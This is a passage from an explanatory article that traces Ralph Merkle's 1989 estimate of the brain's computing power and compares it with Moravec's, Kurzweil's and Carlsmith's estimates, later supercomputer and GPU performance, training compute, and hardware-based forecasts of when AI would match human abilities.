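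Ranvier ops, the unit Merkle used, account for very little of the brain's actual energy use. Carrying impulses along myelinated fibres takes less than 1% of the energy used in white matter, the tissue made up largely of those fibres, according to Yang, Park and Lu (2023) in *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases*. The brain therefore performs far fewer Ranvier ops than Merkle's upper limit allows.

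His starting point, that moving signals uses much of the energy in computing, has held up better. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts and computation 0.1 watts. These figures contrast with Howarth and colleagues' shares partly because Levy and Calvert defined the parts of the energy budget differently. The imbalance is even greater in electronic hardware. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

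### How far the brain is from the limits of physics

Merkle's limit is specific to nerve fibres. The laws of physics set a much looser limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer (not the memory researcher Thomas Landauer) described in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22 because he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is less than half the correct value.

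By this measure, one of Merkle's Ranvier ops uses enough energy to erase 1.7 million bits. Nobody knows how many bits the brain has to erase, so this doesn't show that it wastes nearly all its energy. Sandberg cites a simple model in which a network loses about one bit per neuron per impulse. In that model, 10^11 neurons firing once a second would need at least about 3 × 10^-10 watts. Ma and Guo put the minimum at 2.37 watts. They think the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communication, so they conclude that it is 79% efficient.

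These two minimums differ by a factor of almost ten billion. Ma and Guo's figure depends on the largest capacity permitted by a model in which groups of neurons store information in long repeating patterns of electrical activity. The same model gives the brain 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The model's minimum power implies over nine billion erasures per second for every neuron, which is hard to believe because a neuron sends at most a few hundred impulses per second. Ma and Guo call the limit a rough reference.

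A dispute on the internet forum LessWrong concerned the energy used to send signals along wires, which was also Merkle's subject. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limits on energy. He treated a wire as a chain of tiny segments, each needing a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit, and calculated 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Merkle's Ranvier op, at 5 femtojoules, falls just below that range, and the corrected figures for myelinated fibres fall within it. Cannell reasoned that if the brain is near the limit, machines that match it will have little room to improve their hardware, so he expected slower progress beyond human ability.

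A 2023 reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss, and whether anyone can build a practical computer that way is an engineering question. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of their signals as the brain does, and agreed that he should say so. The reply is right about the physics, so neither Cannell's calculation nor Merkle's sets a permanent limit, though Cannell's may still describe the machines that people know how to build.

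### From physical events to useful computation

Even with a perfect count of synapse operations, we would not know how much arithmetic a computer needs to do the brain's work. Sandberg illustrates this with two models of a single neuron. A detailed model that follows the flow of ions through the membrane takes about 1,200 floating-point operations per millisecond of activity, while a simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. If the simplified model captures what matters about a neuron, the computer can leave out most of the physical detail and do about a hundredth of the arithmetic.

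The difference between a brain and a computer can be much larger for whole tasks. A person might need an hour to add up a thousand numbers, using billions of neurons throughout, while a computer needs microseconds. The brain's energy use shows that 20 watts is enough for human thought, but a different design might need far less.

Merkle's estimate could also be too low. His ceiling covers only the events he counted, and a synapse may do more with each signal than a single addition. Cannell allows up to ten arithmetic operations per signal. Sandberg mentions Paul Thagard's 2002 proposal that the brain's computing elements might be as small as individual protein molecules, which would far outnumber neurons. Sandberg is sceptical, partly because graphics processors when he wrote could already transcribe speech fairly well with a tiny fraction of the computing power that such large estimates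 imply.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy published a long report on how much computing would be enough. Sandberg doubted that anyone could find a firm minimum before understanding intelligence itself, and he added that nobody would need one by then.

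## How the estimate was used beside Moravec's to date human-level AI

Merkle never said when human-level AI would arrive. Since 1974, Moravec had been forecasting when the hardware for it would exist. His estimates of the brain's computing power were close to Merkle's, so later writers often listed the two together.

### Moravec's moving dates

Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he took up the question in the early 1970s, when his computer was far too slow to process stereo images in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only some theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain does about 10^12 operations per second, a million times as many as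 AI researchers' computers could do.

When Moravec first wrote up his estimate in 1974, transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade and Intel was making a computer on a single chip. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could connect a million such chips within about ten years. He later changed both the estimate and his date for human-level AI.

| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
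|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | An Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Most of the delay comes from the price of the machine. Nobody funded an AI Apollo project, so Moravec ended up asking when the hardware would cost no more than a personal computer. If computing gets a hundred times cheaper every decade, each factor of ten takes five years. Cutting the price from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 then takes 32 years, and the hundredfold rise in the brain estimate adds only ten. Together they move the predicted date from 1984 to 2026.

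Moravec set out his later calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina does this for a million points about ten times a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. In 1988 he had scaled the retina's figure up to the whole brain by the number of nerve cells. By 1998 he preferred to scale by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

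Moravec thought chess supported this figure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain at 3 × 10^15 instructions per second.

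Merkle's retina result is not much of an independent check on Moravec's estimate, because Merkle shared Moravec's method and thanked him for his comments. Their totals agree more closely than their inputs do. Both allowed 100 steps for each detection, but Merkle assumed 100 detections a second at each point while Moravec assumed ten, so Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's. Moravec made up the difference in his 1988 total by treating the brain as 10,000 times the size of the retina, the top of Merkle's range.

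Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory was about 270,000 times Merkle's. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes, while Merkle estimated a few hundred megabytes.

### What Merkle predicted

Merkle's own predictions were about hardware. IBM was building the TF-1, a parallel computer meant to reach 10^12 FLOP/s, and he expected it to be working in 1991. Time's *Technology* described plans for 33,000 processors, 4,000 miles of internal wiring and a switching device 80 feet across. The TF-1's intended speed matches only the low end of Merkle's retina-based estimate and is a tenth of the lowest figure in his final range.

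Further ahead, he expected nanotechnology to produce a desktop computer that could perform 10^25 gate operations per second, with abilities "equivalent to a billion to a trillion human beings". The billion is 10^25 divided by 10^16, the top of his range, and the trillion is 10^25 divided by 10^13, the bottom.

However, the division mixes units. A gate operation is one logic step on one or two bits, and a digital circuit needs hundreds or thousands of them to add or multiply two numbers. If imitating one brain operation takes a thousand gate operations, the desktop machine would have the computing power of a million to a billion people. By Rolf Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per gate operation at that speed would release at least 29 kilowatts of heat at room temperature, so the machine would have to avoid erasing most of its bits.

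Donaldson's objections about software, computer design and benchmarks did not change Merkle's expectations. In his reply, Merkle pointed out that the basic delay in a biological system is about a millisecond, while in future computers it would be less than a nanosecond. He concluded that machines would be over a million times faster than people at solving the same problems. This holds only if the machine needs about as many steps in a row as the brain does. A program that needed a million steps for each of the brain's would gain nothing, and in 1989 nobody had a program for general intelligence whose steps they could count. Merkle conceded that much of what engineers knew about sequential computers would probably not help with some parallel problems.

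### How later forecasters used the numbers

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a table of published estimates. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, later reproduced it on its page *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The table includes two estimates from Merkle, one based on his energy limit and the other on his retina scale-up, and Moravec's estimate of 10^14. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate is 2 × 10^16, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. Bostrom himself had earlier estimated 10^17, assuming 5,000 synapses per neuron and 100 signals per second, each carrying five bits.

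The two higher figures depend heavily on those rates. Lennie calculated from energy use that the average cortical neuron can sustain less than one impulse per second. At one impulse per second, Kurzweil's estimate falls to 10^14 and Bostrom's to about 2.5 × 10^15, both within Merkle's range.

The estimates in the table range from 10^12 to 10^28. The highest assumes that tiny protein tubes inside cells do the computing and switch every nanosecond. AI Impacts warns that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible. Agreement between entries is weak evidence that they are right, especially for Merkle's retina entry and Moravec's, which share a method.

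Sandberg and Bostrom also made their own estimates, of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, for emulating a brain at various levels of detail. That is a more demanding task than matching human abilities, since a machine may be able to do what people do without reproducing the brain's activity. Drexler compared AI programs with parts of the brain that do similar jobs, and concluded that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would match the brain's basic functional capacity.

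A forecaster needs a trend in computing costs to turn such a number into a date. Sandberg and Bostrom used trends in which computing power per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. Merkle's range spans three tenfold increases, so it spreads the date by 11 to 19 years. The choice of trend can shift the date even more. For a million-dollar machine capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, the supercomputer trend gave 2019 and the trend for ordinary computers gave 2042.

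Kurzweil and Moravec then allowed extra time for software. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that people would largely master the software for intelligence by 2029. Moravec expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post from around 2008, compares the two. It estimates that human-level thought needs 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, and predicts affordable hardware by 2020 and, by about 2030, that most AIs will be more intelligent than most people.

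The most thorough later estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Its bibliography lists Merkle's 1989 article, and three of Carlsmith's methods resemble Merkle's: he counted signals at synapses, scaled up from a part of the brain, and derived a limit from the energy supply. He gave most weight to the first method. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

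Carlsmith's range contains all of Merkle's, partly by coincidence. Carlsmith assumed that synapses receive signals at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than Merkle's figure, but at the top of his range he allowed 100 times as much arithmetic for each signal.

Carlsmith trusted the retina much less as a basis for estimating the brain's computing power than Merkle and Moravec had. In his shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he notes that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith scaled these up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, compared with 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's starting point. The networks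 may do far more arithmetic than the job requires, so the higher range is weak evidence too. But the retina doesn't provide the firm conversion factor Moravec hoped for.

### When the hardware arrived

The TF-1 did not meet the date Merkle gave. Two years after that date, IBM's Watson research centre installed a machine with a peak speed of 16 billion FLOP/s, about a sixtieth of the TF-1's target, according to the supercomputer list TOP500. The speed record passed 10^12 only in December 1996. *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* reports that part of a machine for the US Department of Energy reached 1.06 × 10^12 FLOP/s on a standard test. That part had 7,264 Pentium Pro processors, according to Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. IBM agreed to install a computer of this speed for academic researchers in 1998, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's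 announcement, *NPACI to Install IBM Teraflops Supercomputer at SDSC* (1998).

By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed 10^13, the bottom of Merkle's range. Moravec reports that Virginia Tech passed that mark in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars. Japan's K computer passed 10^16, the top of the range, in 2011. Supercomputers therefore crossed Merkle's range in about a decade, close to the 11 years that the faster trend implies.

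Affordable devices came later, mostly as graphics processors. Around 2008 they cost about $2,500 per 10^12 operations per second. By 2020 a single NVIDIA V100, which cost about $10,000, could do up to 10^14 operations per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) gives about 5 × 10^16 for one of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which entered volume production in 2026.

That last number counts much smaller operations than the supercomputer records do. They are operations on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and the count includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. With 16-bit numbers, Sharma's figures imply only about 4 × 10^15 for Rubin's predecessor, the B200. Whether a single chip had reached the top of Merkle's range before 2026 therefore depends on how precise the arithmetic has to be, which Merkle's term "operations" doesn't specify.

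Hardware met Moravec's 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. In 2020, the V100 offered ten times as much for that price. Kurzweil's forecast was far too early by his own estimate of the brain. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020, some 2,000 times less than the 2 × 10^16 he thought the brain required. With the lowest figure in Merkle's range, Kurzweil's date would have been almost exactly right.

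### Training takes far more computation than running

Even a correct estimate of the brain's speed gives only the hardware needed to run a finished system. Modern AI systems must first be trained, by processing examples repeatedly and adjusting their settings to improve the results. ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training.

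The gap is very large for the newest systems. Sharma writes that a leading training run draws as much power as a small city for weeks, and puts the realistic efficiency of current hardware at 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, a run drawing 100 megawatts for 60 days would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need more than 1,600 years to do this. A brain at the top of Merkle's range performs about 10^25 operations in its first 30 years. The training run therefore uses roughly 50 times as much computation as the brain does in those years, or 50,000 times as much if the brain is at the bottom of his range.

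In 1998 Moravec predicted that large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. He was right about the arrangement but underestimated the difference in scale. The 100-megawatt run above performs 10^20 operations per second, a million times his estimate for a brain.

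Estimating the computation needed for training also makes Donaldson's software objection easier to measure. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used his estimates, along with other assumptions, to forecast when people would be able to train various kinds of AI system. Such a forecast uses the brain's speed to help estimate the computation needed for training, but the forecaster still has to guess how much training would produce human abilities.

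### How large a trained model is

AI models also take up far more memory than Merkle thought a person's knowledge would. By 2025 the largest publicly downloadable models had reached a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At four bits each, these fill 500 gigabytes, more than a thousand times Merkle's estimate of a few hundred megabytes.

The comparison is loose because the model's file size is closer to a measure of its capacity than of what it has learned. Some of the parameters may be redundant, as Merkle thought many synapses were. The model has also processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more facts. It might be fairer to compare the file size with the capacity of the brain tissue, estimated from recent synapse measurements at tens of terabytes, which is about a hundred times larger.

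### Whether AI's progress supports hardware-based timelines

By late 2026, the best AI systems were doing expert-level work in mathematics and programming. They were less dependable on open-ended tasks, and experts disagreed about how soon AI would match people at everything.

This progress supports Moravec's claim that computing power determines how fast AI advances. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec explains why AI research had seemed stuck. Computers got cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but spending on each machine fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. When the available power passed 100 MIPS in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. Carlsmith also names the supply of computing power as a key contributor to AI's recent progress. McCarthy's belief that 1970s computers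 were already fast enough has found no such support.

The progress is much weaker evidence for particular dates. Supercomputers reached the bottom of Merkle's range in the early 2000s, and single chips passed the top, at low precision, only around 2026. Human-level AI would have seemed to confirm the estimate if it had arrived at almost any time in between.

Sharma's figures for the world's computing capacity imply that machines devoted to AI could perform 2 to 11 × 10^21 operations per second in 2024. At 10^13 operations per second per brain, the bottom of Merkle's range, that is equivalent to 200 million to 1.1 billion people, and AI was plainly not doing that much work. At 10^16, it is equivalent to 200,000 to 1.1 million people, which is easier to believe. Either the bottom of Merkle's range is too low, or the software of 2024 used its hardware far less well than a brain does, and operation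 counts alone are not enough to determine which.
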